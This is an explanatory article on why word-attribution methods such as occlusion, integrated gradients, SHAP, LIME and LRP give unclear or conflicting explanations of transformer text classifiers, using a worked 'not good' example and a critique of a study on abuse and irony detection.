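# Why post-hoc word attributions for text classifiers are often unclear or unfaithful

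## How attribution methods score the words of a sentence

Text classifiers sort writing into categories, such as comments into abusive and harmless or news stories into topics. Most of the accurate ones are transformers, neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why a particular comment landed in a particular category. Attribution methods try to explain such predictions. They take a trained classifier and one text, and score each word or piece of a word by how much it contributed to the prediction. Software usually shows the scores as a heat map, with strong colours on the high-scoring words. The methods are called post-hoc because people run them after training, on a model that wasn't designed to make its predictions explainable.

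The scores can be useful for finding problems that a classifier's accuracy does not reveal. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. Word scores showed that a prediction rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

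Two attribution methods can give the same word in the same sentence opposite scores. Retraining the classifier from a different random start can change which words are highlighted. Tests for ranking explanations give conflicting results, and people from different backgrounds disagree about which words should be highlighted. Careless practice causes some of these problems, but the formulas themselves cause a good part of them, as even a two-word sentence can show.

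### From words to a class score

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers learned in training. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. BERT-base, the model used in many experiments on this subject, has twelve layers.

Each layer mixes the tokens through a step called attention. From every token's vector the layer computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to one. The token's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix form:

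A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),  O = AV

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns any row of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats the process. After the first layer, the vector for "good" carries information from the "not" before it.

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) built a classifier in the usual way. They took a BERT model already trained on large amounts of plain text, added a linear layer with one output per class, and trained the model further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The linear layer outputs class scores, or logits, and a softmax converts them into probabilities. An attribution method can explain either the logit or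 the probability, and published studies do both.

Attention weights can be read directly as word scores, but *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that they leave out the values, the feed-forward networks and the connections that bypass attention.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A list of word scores can be judged by its faithfulness and its plausibility, two qualities that researchers had often conflated before Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated them in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers usually measure plausibility by the explanation's overlap with a human rationale, the set of words that a person marked as the evidence for a label.

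An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. If a developer trains a second program on explanations that people wrote, the program's explanations will sound sensible, but nothing ties them to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing and the judge wrongly believes it shows how the model made its prediction, the error has legal consequences.

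They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether explanations help users. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany correct predictions, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe how the model works.

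From this they conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, since people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor should it use human-marked rationales, since an explanation should work just as well on the model's mistakes, where the human evidence points to a different label. Tests have to examine the model's behaviour instead, for instance by deleting the high-scoring words and recording how the prediction changes.

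Jacovi and Goldberg say that heat maps assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. They do not endorse this assumption. They also think strict faithfulness is unattainable, because an explanation is shorter than the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They would prefer researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, by task or by type of input.

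### Removing one word at a time

An invented sentiment model gives each text a positivity score f, where a score above zero means a favourable text. The model gives 0 to the empty text, +2 to "good", −0.5 to "not", and −1.5 to "not good". These four scores fully describe the model's behaviour on these two words.

Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, is the most direct way to score them. Remove one token, run the model again, and subtract:

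occlusion score of token i = f(full text) − f(text without token i)

For the example:

- "not": f("not good") − f("good") = −1.5 − 2 = −3.5
- "good": f("not good") − f("not") = −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0

Both scores are correctly negative. Removing "not" turns the text into praise. Removing "good" leaves only "not", which scores −0.5, still less negative than "not good". So the presence of "good" lowers the score in this sentence.

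The two scores add up to −4.5, three times the −1.5 that the model gave the text. If each word kept its separate effect, "not good" would score −0.5 + 2 = +1.5. The actual score is 3 points lower. This difference of −3 is an interaction, an effect of the pair beyond the sum of the separate effects. Removing either word removes the interaction, so occlusion counts the full −3 twice, once in each word's score.

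Every attribution method needs a baseline, an "empty" input against which it measures a token's contribution. In occlusion, the baseline is whatever replaces the removed token, and practice varies. One can simply delete the token. Atanasova and colleagues overwrite it with a token of value zero, while You and colleagues leave it in place and block the other tokens from attending to it. The choice can matter because each option changes the sentence in a slightly different way, and the classifier's training data may not have included any of the resulting inputs. Occlusion requires one extra run of the model per token, which is tolerable for a tweet but slow for thousands of long reviews.

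### Gradients, and turning a vector into one number

A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when someone nudges each input a little. Nobody can nudge a word, but the numbers in its embedding are ordinary numbers, and the software that trains neural networks computes the gradient for all of them in one backward pass. Gradient times input multiplies each of these rates by the value it belongs to:

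gradient × input for entry i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The product estimates how much the output would change if the entry were set to zero, assuming the rate of change stays constant. The implicit baseline is therefore an embedding of zeros.

To apply this to the example, give each word a dial that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), n for "not" and g for "good", and let the score change in a straight line as either dial turns while the other stays put. Only one formula does this and also reproduces the four known scores:

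f(n, g) = −0.5n + 2g − 3ng

The last term is the interaction. At n = g = 1 the gradients are:

- "not": ∂f/∂n = −0.5 − 3g = −3.5
- "good": ∂f/∂g = 2 − 3n = −1.0

Multiplying the gradient by the input value of 1 leaves it unchanged, so gradient times input gives exactly the occlusion scores. The two methods agree because the score is linear in each input when the other is fixed, so the slope gives the exact drop in score when that input is set to zero. In a real transformer, the score is not linear between a word's embedding and zero, so the two methods give different results.

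A real embedding has hundreds of entries, each with its own gradient, but the heat map needs one number per token, so we also have to choose how to combine the entries' scores. Suppose "good" had only three entries and their gradient-times-input products were 0.9, −1.2 and −0.7. Adding them gives −1.0, which is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. The mean is −0.33. The L1 norm, which adds up the sizes without their signs, is 2.8. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, is about 1.66. Because a norm can never be negative, it can't distinguish words that support the prediction from words that count against it.

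How a method combines the values for a token's embedding dimensions into one score makes a large difference. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with human-marked rationales, Atanasova and colleagues rated explanations of a fine-tuned BERT on several quality measures and averaged the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient times input scored 0.796 with the L2 norm and 0.364 with the mean, while random attributions scored 0.201. They suspect that taking the mean of hundreds of values smooths away the differences between tokens.

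Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, had BERT choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, and checked how often the verb's subject was among the two top-scoring tokens. It was among them 77.5% of the time with a norm of the plain gradient, 29.2% with the dot product of that gradient and the embedding, and 8% with random scores. This favours norms, but the benchmark assumes that the model relies on the subject. It also counts only the top-ranked tokens, so a method gains little from getting the signs right.

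### Adding up gradients along a path

A plain gradient can be zero even for an input that determines the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit, although x is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

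Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to collect the gradient all the way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the path between them is a straight line. In the flat example the path crosses the rising stretch and x gets its full credit of 1. For "not good", with both dials at zero as the baseline, the path turns them up together, so n = g = α:

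- "not": ∫₀¹ (−0.5 − 3α) dα = −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0
- "good": ∫₀¹ (2 − 3α) dα = 2 − 1.5 = +0.5

"Good" now has a positive score. The two scores add up to −1.5, which is exactly f("not good") minus f(empty text). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove it for integrated gradients in general.

Computers approximate the integral by adding up gradients at a number of points. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that with a single point and a baseline of zero, the result is gradient times input. In the example, the score for "good" changes sign as steps are added, from −1.0 with one step to −0.25 with two, 0 with three and +0.425 with twenty. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to approximate the integral within 5%, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the expected total. This check is useful even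 in the example, where the total is still 10% off at twenty steps and it takes forty to reduce the error to 5%.

For text, they recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They concede that this is not a valid input, since no word has that embedding, but justify it by observing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The points along the path are not words either. The baseline matters as much as the formula. Sarpong and Commey show with a simple product of two inputs that moving the baseline reassigns all the credit, and the same happens here. If the path starts from "good" rather than from the empty text, only the input for "not" changes, so "not" gets −3.5 and "good" gets 0. Those scores are also complete, but they add up to the difference between the outputs for "not good" and "good".

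### Averaging over every order of arrival

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For text, the members are tokens and the winnings are the model's score. Let the tokens enter an empty text one at a time, write down how much each changes the score on arrival, and average over all possible orders. With N for the set of all tokens, d for their number, and S for the tokens already present:

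φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the tokens in S arrive before token i, and v(S) is the score when only the tokens in S are present. Two words have only two orders:

- "not" first: "not" brings −0.5, then "good" brings −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0
- "good" first: "good" brings +2, then "not" brings −1.5 − 2 = −3.5

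The averages are (−0.5 − 3.5)/2 = −2.0 for "not" and (2 − 1.0)/2 = +0.5 for "good", the same as integrated gradients. Both methods split the interaction of −3 equally between the two words. Occlusion is equivalent to using only the case in which a word is added last.

Shapley values and integrated gradients match on the formula with the dials because it is linear in each input separately. The two methods agree on every such function, a result that *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) credits to a 2011 paper by Sun and Sundararajan. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) proves it for a plain product, and also shows that the methods agree when the inputs do not interact. Outside these two cases, they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ =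 3 with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller input at every point of the path, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned Shapley values into a practical tool called SHAP. They prove that Shapley values are the only scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output minus its baseline output. An absent feature must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, the feature's score must not fall.

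The proof takes as given the model's score when some words are missing, and SHAP uses its baseline to compute that score. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output over texts that contain the known words, then approximate it by treating the words as independent or by filling the gaps with an average input. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the name Baseline Shapley for another option, which puts a fixed baseline value in each gap. The calculation above does this with the empty text. These options can give the words different scores. Suppose that "not" was always followed by "good" in the training data. Averaging over texts that contain "not" would then change the value of "not" alone from −0.5 to −1.5. If the other values stayed the same, the score for "good" would rise from +0.5 to +1.0 and the score for "not" would fall from −2.0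 to −2.5, with no change to the model.

Computing Shapley values exactly is impractical for all but short texts, because d tokens have 2ᵈ subsets, more than a million for a sentence of twenty tokens. Programs instead sample token orders at random or use Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which recovers the values from a weighted regression.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

The regression idea comes from LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results:

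g(z) = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ, with zᵢ = 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing

The weights wᵢ are the attributions. The fit minimises squared error over all copies, and copies closer to the original count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues measure this closeness as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original text and σ is a width the user picks. They also limit how many words can have a weight, to keep the explanation short. The baseline is the text with the word deleted, as in occlusion, except that other words may be missing too.

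"Not good" has only four copies: the full text, "not", "good" and the empty text. If all four are weighted equally, the best linear fit gives −2.0 to "not" and +0.5 to "good", which are again the Shapley values. This fit misses the true score of every copy by 0.75, because a linear model has no term for the two words together.

If each missing word multiplies a copy's weight by a factor a, the fitted score for "good" is 2 − 3/(1 + a) and the score for "not" is −0.5 − 3/(1 + a). With a = 1, these are the values just given. With a = ½, the empty text counts a quarter as much as the full one, and "good" scores 0 while "not" scores −2.5. As a approaches zero, the empty text stops affecting the fit, and the scores approach the occlusion values of −1.0 and −3.5. Changing how local the explanation is can therefore change the sign of the score for "good". Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's choices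 of such settings as heuristic.

Kernel SHAP replaces them with weights that make the regression return Shapley values for any function. These weights are infinite for the full and the empty text, so the fit must match the function's output on both exactly. In the example, w₀ must therefore be 0 and the two scores must add up to −1.5. The two single words get equal weight, so the regression then minimizes (−0.5 − w for "not")² + (2 − w for "good")² under that constraint. The solution is −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good".

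### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP for short, works inside the network. It starts with the class score at the output and hands it back, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. Each layer passes on the total that it received, apart from whatever the network's built-in constants, its biases, absorb. For a linear layer in which input i adds zᵢⱼ to output j, the common rule is:

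Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

R stands for relevance, the share of the score, and zⱼ is the value of output j. Each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added, and the tiny number ε prevents division by zero. LRP has no explicit baseline, but Lundberg and Lee, citing earlier work, describe it as a comparison with a network whose neurons are all zero.

Attention is harder for LRP to handle because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. One version of LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. A newer version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the two factors of a product. In −0.5n + 2g − 3ng, AttnLRP's rule splits the −3 into −1.5 for each word, so "not" again scores −2.0 and "good" scores +0.5. If we instead treat "not" as an attention weight and hold it constant, the whole −3 goes to "good",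 so "not" scores −0.5 and "good" scores −1.0.

A weakness of LRP, but not of the other methods, is that its scores can depend on how the function is written. You et al. show this with the product x₁x₂x₃ at the values 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If relevance is halved at each multiplication, computing the product as (x₁x₂)x₃ gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing it as x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6. Occlusion gives each input 24 in both cases.

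The sentiment example has the same problem. Its formula can be rewritten, without changing the function, as −0.5n + g(2 − 3n). The product is now 1 × (−1) = −1, and half of it, −0.5, goes to "good". The other half goes to the bracket, where the linear rule assigns −1.5 to "not" and +1.0 to the constant 2, which belongs to no word. Adding the −0.5 from the first term gives "not" a final score of −2.0, while "good" scores −0.5 instead of the +0.5 it received before the formula was rearranged.

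### Why "good" can have either sign

| Method | Baseline | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | token deleted, zeroed or masked | −3.5 | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| Gradient × input | zero embedding (implicit) | −3.5 | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| Integrated gradients | zero embedding | −2.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | gaps left empty | −2.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| LIME | words deleted, nearer copies count more | −2.0 to −3.5 | +0.5 to −1.0 | −1.5 to −4.5 |
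| LRP, products halved | neurons at zero (implicit) | −2.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The −1.0 and the +0.5 are both computed correctly with full information about the model, but they measure different things. A moderator who wonders what would have happened had the writer left out "good" needs the −1.0. An analyst who has to divide the whole −1.5 among the words needs a rule for sharing the interaction. Under an equal split, "good" gets +0.5, which is its own +2 plus half of the −3. Neither list can show that "good" is positive alone and negative after "not", which is what most readers would want to know.

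Sarpong and Commey turn this into the principle that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline and the other choices behind the scores. The principle is sensible, but it does not excuse the sign change in LRP, where the question, the rule and the function all stayed the same and only the order of the arithmetic changed. Jacovi and Goldberg list, among the assumptions behind existing tests, that a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions. LRP fails by that standard. One could argue that the two programs carry out different steps and that a faithful account of those steps should differ, but it is hard to take the grouping of a three-way product seriously as a difference in reasoning.

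In trained classifiers, the methods disagree more than the matches in the table suggest. You and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two sets of film reviews, the short sentences of SST and the longer texts of IMDB, and measured how well each method's scores correlated with occlusion, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Integrated gradients scored −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB. AttnLRP scored 0.22 and 0.25, and the version of LRP that holds attention weights constant scored 0.52 and 0.26. Occlusion is only one of several references, and You and colleagues acknowledge that masking tokens may itself give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Still, a correlation of zero means that a reader can infer almost nothing from a review's integrated gradients about the effect of deleting its words.

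Heat maps can also hide the disagreement. If they use a norm instead of a signed sum, "good" gets a score of 1.0 from one calculation and 0.5 from the other. Both scores are positive, so a reader who sees "good" highlighted in a sentence classified as negative cannot tell whether the word raised or lowered the classifier's score.

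## Three explanation methods applied to an abusive message and an ironic post

People who want to explain a classifier often run several attribution methods on the same text and compare the highlighted words. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on an abusive chat message and a social media post that might be ironic, and each method highlights different words. The paper interprets these differences as a sign that judging abuse and irony is subjective, but the two examples give little support for that interpretation. The methods probably explained different outputs of the classifier, and other researchers have found plenty of disagreement between methods on texts that require no subjective judgment.

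### Majority labels and soft labels

The explanations were a small part of a paper about training labels. Several people usually label each text in a dataset, and developers usually keep only the majority's answer. Muscato and colleagues wanted the classifier to learn from the minority's answers too. They fine-tuned two transformers, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, on four datasets: hate speech on the social network Gab, abuse in conversations between people and chatbots (ConvAbuse), irony in posts from Twitter and Reddit (EPIC), and the stances of news articles on controversial topics. Some of the models learned from majority labels. Others learned from soft labels, which represent the annotators' votes as a probability for each class. For these models, training minimised

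loss = −Σᵢ Σ꜀ p_hum(yᵢ = c | xᵢ) · log p_θ(yᵢ = c | xᵢ)

where p_hum is the soft label of text xᵢ for class c and p_θ is the model's probability. If the soft label is 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is smallest when the model also outputs 0.7 and 0.3. A soft-label model should therefore be unsure about a text that divided the annotators and sure about one that didn't.

Soft labels brought the models' probabilities closer to the annotators' votes on all four datasets. They also beat majority labels in seven of eight comparisons on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the rare abusive class as much weight as the common harmless one. The exception was RoBERTa on ConvAbuse, where macro-F1 fell from 61 to 49, close to the score of about 45 that a classifier would get by labelling every message harmless.

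Unfortunately, this seems to be the model they explained. They chose models by average confidence, and the soft-label RoBERTa had the highest on ConvAbuse, at 98%. For EPIC, they used the same criterion and chose a model trained on majority labels.

### Two predictions the models were unsure of

Muscato and colleagues ranked the test texts by the model's confidence, took the five lowest, and printed the two they considered most representative. They explained both with LIME, SHAP and layer integrated gradients (LIG), a variant of integrated gradients that computes its scores at a layer inside the network. For LIG, they used a vector of zeros as the baseline.

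| | Chat message (ConvAbuse) | Social media post (EPIC) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | harmless 0.0, abusive 1.0 | not ironic 0.9, ironic 0.1 |
| Model's confidence | 0.55, for "abusive" | 0.57 |
| LIG | "fucker" strongest, then "don't" and "have" | "suburbs" strongest, also "tiny", "fun" and "gay" |
| SHAP | output of 0.036, which the paper reads as "harmless" | "shorts" and "gay" lower the output; output of 0.044, read as "not ironic" |
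| LIME | "motherfucker" 0.63, "abuse" 0.15, "I" 0.09, "up" 0.06 | "fleece" 0.14, "shorts" 0.11, "gay" 0.09, read as "ironic" |

In the chat message, LIG and LIME both pick out the insult. LIG scores tokens and LIME scored whole words here, so LIG's "fucker" is presumably part of the word that LIME ranked first. The other words they pick out differ, and LIG's include "don't" and "have", which are odd evidence of abuse.

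The explanations of the post have less in common. "Gay" is the only word in all three lists, and LIG counts it towards "not ironic" while LIME counts it towards "ironic".

### Which output the methods explained

The paper says that LIG, SHAP and LIME each predict a class, and that SHAP's class for the chat message differs from that of the other two. But an attribution method does not classify messages. If the output attached to an explanation contradicts the classifier, there is an error in the set-up or in how the number was read.

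SHAP's scores have to add up to the model's output minus its baseline output, so we can check the 0.036. If SHAP had explained the probability of abuse, the output would have been 0.55. If it had explained the log-odds, the output would have been log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. It could have explained the logit of one class, but a single logit does not determine the prediction. A logit of 0.036 for "abusive" gives a probability of 0.55 only if the logit for "harmless" is about −0.165. The 0.036 could also be the distance from the baseline output, which doesn't correspond to a class either. The post has the same problem, since 0.044 matches neither a probability of 0.57 or 0.43 nor log-odds of ±0.28.

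LIME can contradict the classifier for a different reason. Its linear model's output on the original text can differ from the classifier's, as it did on "not good". When the classifier's confidence is 0.57, a small difference is enough to put the linear model on the other side of 0.5. Picking the texts on which the classifier is least confident makes such contradictions much more likely.

LIME's weight of 0.63 for the insult in the chat message also looks strange. LIME's weights are usually in units of probability, so this one would mean that deleting the insult lowers the probability of abuse by 0.63, but that probability was only 0.55 to begin with. Either the linear fit was poor for this text or LIME explained some other output.

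### Whether subjectivity explains the differences

Muscato and colleagues conclude that the inconsistencies between the methods highlight "the inherent subjectivity of target tasks", where interpretations depend on annotators' backgrounds, experiences and values. They add that these inconsistencies fit the variation in human judgements.

The chat message is a poor example of this, because every annotator called it abusive. The soft-label model should have learned to be nearly certain about such a message, so its confidence of 0.55 is a mistake and can't reflect divided opinion. ConvAbuse also had the least disagreement of the four datasets, at 46% against 66% to 73% for the others. The thesis proposal *Towards Multi-Perspective NLP Systems* (Muscato, 2025) reports full agreement on 86% of the ConvAbuse texts in a version prepared for a competition. That is hard to reconcile with the 46% figure,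 but ConvAbuse has the most agreement in both comparisons.

Annotators disagreed about the post, perhaps more than the 0.9 suggests. Muscato and colleagues report that EPIC had at most five annotators per post, so 0.9 can't be a simple share of the votes. They say they made the soft labels with a softmax. If they applied it to the vote counts, a three-to-one vote would become 0.88 and 0.12, so a quarter of the annotators may have found the post ironic. However, the model they explained here was trained on majority labels, which leave out the minority's votes.

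A more basic problem is that the paper never tests whether annotators' perspectives change the highlighted words. For each text, the three methods explained a single trained model, and none of them had any information about who the annotators were. A test would have to keep the method fixed and vary the annotators, for example by training one model on each group's labels and explaining both models' predictions for the same text.

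Subjectivity could matter more indirectly. Texts that divide people might contain conflicting evidence, and a model might combine that evidence in complicated ways that different methods split differently among the words. Muscato and colleagues call for further investigation of the correlation between varying attributions and human subjectivity, and one of the three research questions in Muscato's thesis is how model uncertainty relates to human disagreement. Their conclusion about subjectivity is best read as a hypothesis. Their examples are enough to support their more modest conclusion that relying on a single explanation method is risky.

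One result counts against the idea that harder texts cause explanation methods to diverge. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, sorted texts by how a model's predictions for them developed during training. They expected methods to agree on the texts that the model learned easily, but the methods agreed less on those than on the ambiguous ones. This is only a partial test, because "ambiguous" here means that the model's predictions kept changing, not that annotators disagreed.

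### Measuring how much methods disagree

Two hand-picked texts cannot show how often methods disagree or by how much. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first questioned 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey about how to resolve such conflicts, 86% of the answers were either arbitrary rules, such as trusting a favourite method, or statements that the respondent didn't know.

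The interviews led Krishna and colleagues to six measures. The simplest is the overlap between the k highest-scoring words of two explanations A and B:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared word only if it has the same rank in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has both. The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of words, using either Spearman's rank correlation or the share of word pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Many studies of text use Kendall's τ, which is closely related to this last measure. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated rankings score around 0.

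These measures can give very different results for the same two explanations. Jukić and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Explanation A gives the seven words scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 1.00. Explanation B gives them 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.80. The two heat maps would look alike, with a bright "great" and six pale words. But the pale words are ranked in reverse order, which makes 15 of the 21 pairs discordant, so τ is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99. The top-word overlap is 1 for k = 1 and only 1/3 for k = 3.

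Real explanations have the same problem. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) show a film review sentence for which nearly all the methods highlight "technically", yet the average τ is 0.01. A low rank correlation may therefore only mean that the methods rank the unimportant words differently. Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation for this reason. It is less sensitive to the order of low-scoring words, but it can also hide real differences among them, since one word with a huge score can bring the correlation close to 1.

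Methods disagree a great deal even on the more forgiving measures. Krishna and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted news sentences into world, sports, business and science, a task in which backgrounds and values should matter little. The classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order, and they compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, only a little better than the 0.02 or so expected by chance. The plain gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, compared with 0.25 for two random lists. Rank correlations with other methods were 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for Kernel SHAP.

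Attribution methods seem to agree less with each other on transformers. Neely and colleagues compared five methods on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and on an LSTM that reads in both directions. For LIME and integrated gradients, τ ranged from 0.21 to 0.65 across five datasets on the LSTM, but only from 0.105 to 0.286 on DistilBERT. This means that on DistilBERT the two methods put 55% to 64% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same model, Jukić and colleagues compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT, which measures how each neuron's activation differs from its value on a baseline input. Pearson's correlation between the two was about twice as high as τ, but still only 0.20 to 0.27.

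Jukić and colleagues also raised agreement between explanation methods without changing the labels. During training, they penalised the model when a word's vector drifted far from its original embedding. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences about films, this raised the average Pearson correlation between methods on DistilBERT from 0.31 to 0.57. At least part of the disagreement therefore depends on how the network represents words.

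Neely and colleagues doubt that every prediction has one ideal ranking of words, and they suggest having people check whether explanations match their intuition for the task. The doubt is reasonable, but this check would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Explanations of random labels

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, gave them random labels, and fine-tuned BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, on them. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and a third used a different punctuation mark for each token. Because the labels were random, the models did no better than chance. Kamp and colleagues trained each model with ten random seeds, applied six attribution methods, and recorded the top-scoring token in each of 1,000 test sequences. Without bias,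 each of the 20 positions should hold the top-scoring token about 5% of the time.

Some methods had a strong position bias, which Kamp and colleagues measure as the Jensen–Shannon distance, from 0 to 1, between the positions of the top tokens and an even spread. On BERT with full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 and integrated gradients 0.11. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient was strongly biased towards the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients was more even across positions there but had a lexical bias towards full stops over commas.

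The bias also depended on the model. ModernBERT, the newer model, had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 combinations of method and dataset, but more lexical bias in 15 of 18.

Some of the bias may come from the networks themselves. A network trained on noise may still react slightly more to its first token, and a method that highlights this token would then be faithful to a useless model. But this doesn't easily explain why methods applied to the same trained networks have such different biases, unless the methods measure different things about those networks.

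Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others had the strongest position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the strongest lexical bias in four. This doesn't show that the majority of methods can be trusted. When most methods are close to an even spread, the one that differs most from them will be far from it, and several related methods could also share a bias.

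In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues gave the models a task they could learn. They joined sentences in groups of three, either all causal or all non-causal, and used each group in all six possible orders. Both models told the two kinds apart almost perfectly. Since each sentence appeared equally often in each position, explanations that followed the content should have pointed to the beginning, middle and end equally often. BERT's top words fell somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the bias was 0.11 with a version of SHAP and 0.01 with LIME. These effects are much smaller than those on the random sequences, so the large figures above probably overstate the problem for classifiers that have learned their task.

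All this makes a single heat map hard to interpret. LIG may have highlighted "don't" and "have" in the abusive message because the classifier used those words, or because LIG tends to highlight words like them on this model. Finding out would require running LIG on many other messages.

### What to hold fixed in a comparison

Sarpong and Commey propose several checks before drawing conclusions from a disagreement between methods. They suggest first confirming that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as tokens or whole words, and comparing their baselines and how they treat a word as absent. They then suggest rerunning each method with more samples or steps to see how much of the difference is approximation error. They recommend reporting a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after these checks.

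The explanations of the abusive message fail the first check in two ways. The SHAP output matches neither the model's probability nor its log-odds, and LIG scored pieces of words while LIME scored whole words. LIG also used zero vectors as its baseline, while LIME used missing words.

Approximation error can make two methods disagree even when they estimate the same quantity. Neely and colleagues included Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two fast ways of estimating Shapley values, and used a padding token as the baseline where a method needed one. On DistilBERT, the τ between the two methods was only 0.04 to 0.18. At least one of them must be a poor estimate, which explains the low agreement without any theory about annotators.

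Still, Sarpong and Commey's principle that only methods with matching choices can disagree informatively is too strong. The gap of 1.5 between the occlusion and Shapley scores for "good" in "not good" is half the interaction between the two words, and it would be zero if the model treated them independently. Someone who knows what each method computes can therefore learn about the model from the gap. We can't do this for the chat message and the post because we don't know what SHAP computed.

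The same checks would make the hypothesis of Muscato and colleagues testable. One could explain the same output of a single model for every test text, using the same baseline, and measure how well the methods agree on each text. If subjectivity makes the methods disagree, they should agree less on texts the annotators disagreed on than on unanimously labeled texts of similar length and model confidence. ConvAbuse and EPIC both include each annotator's label, so the data already exist.

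## Deleting the highlighted words to test an explanation

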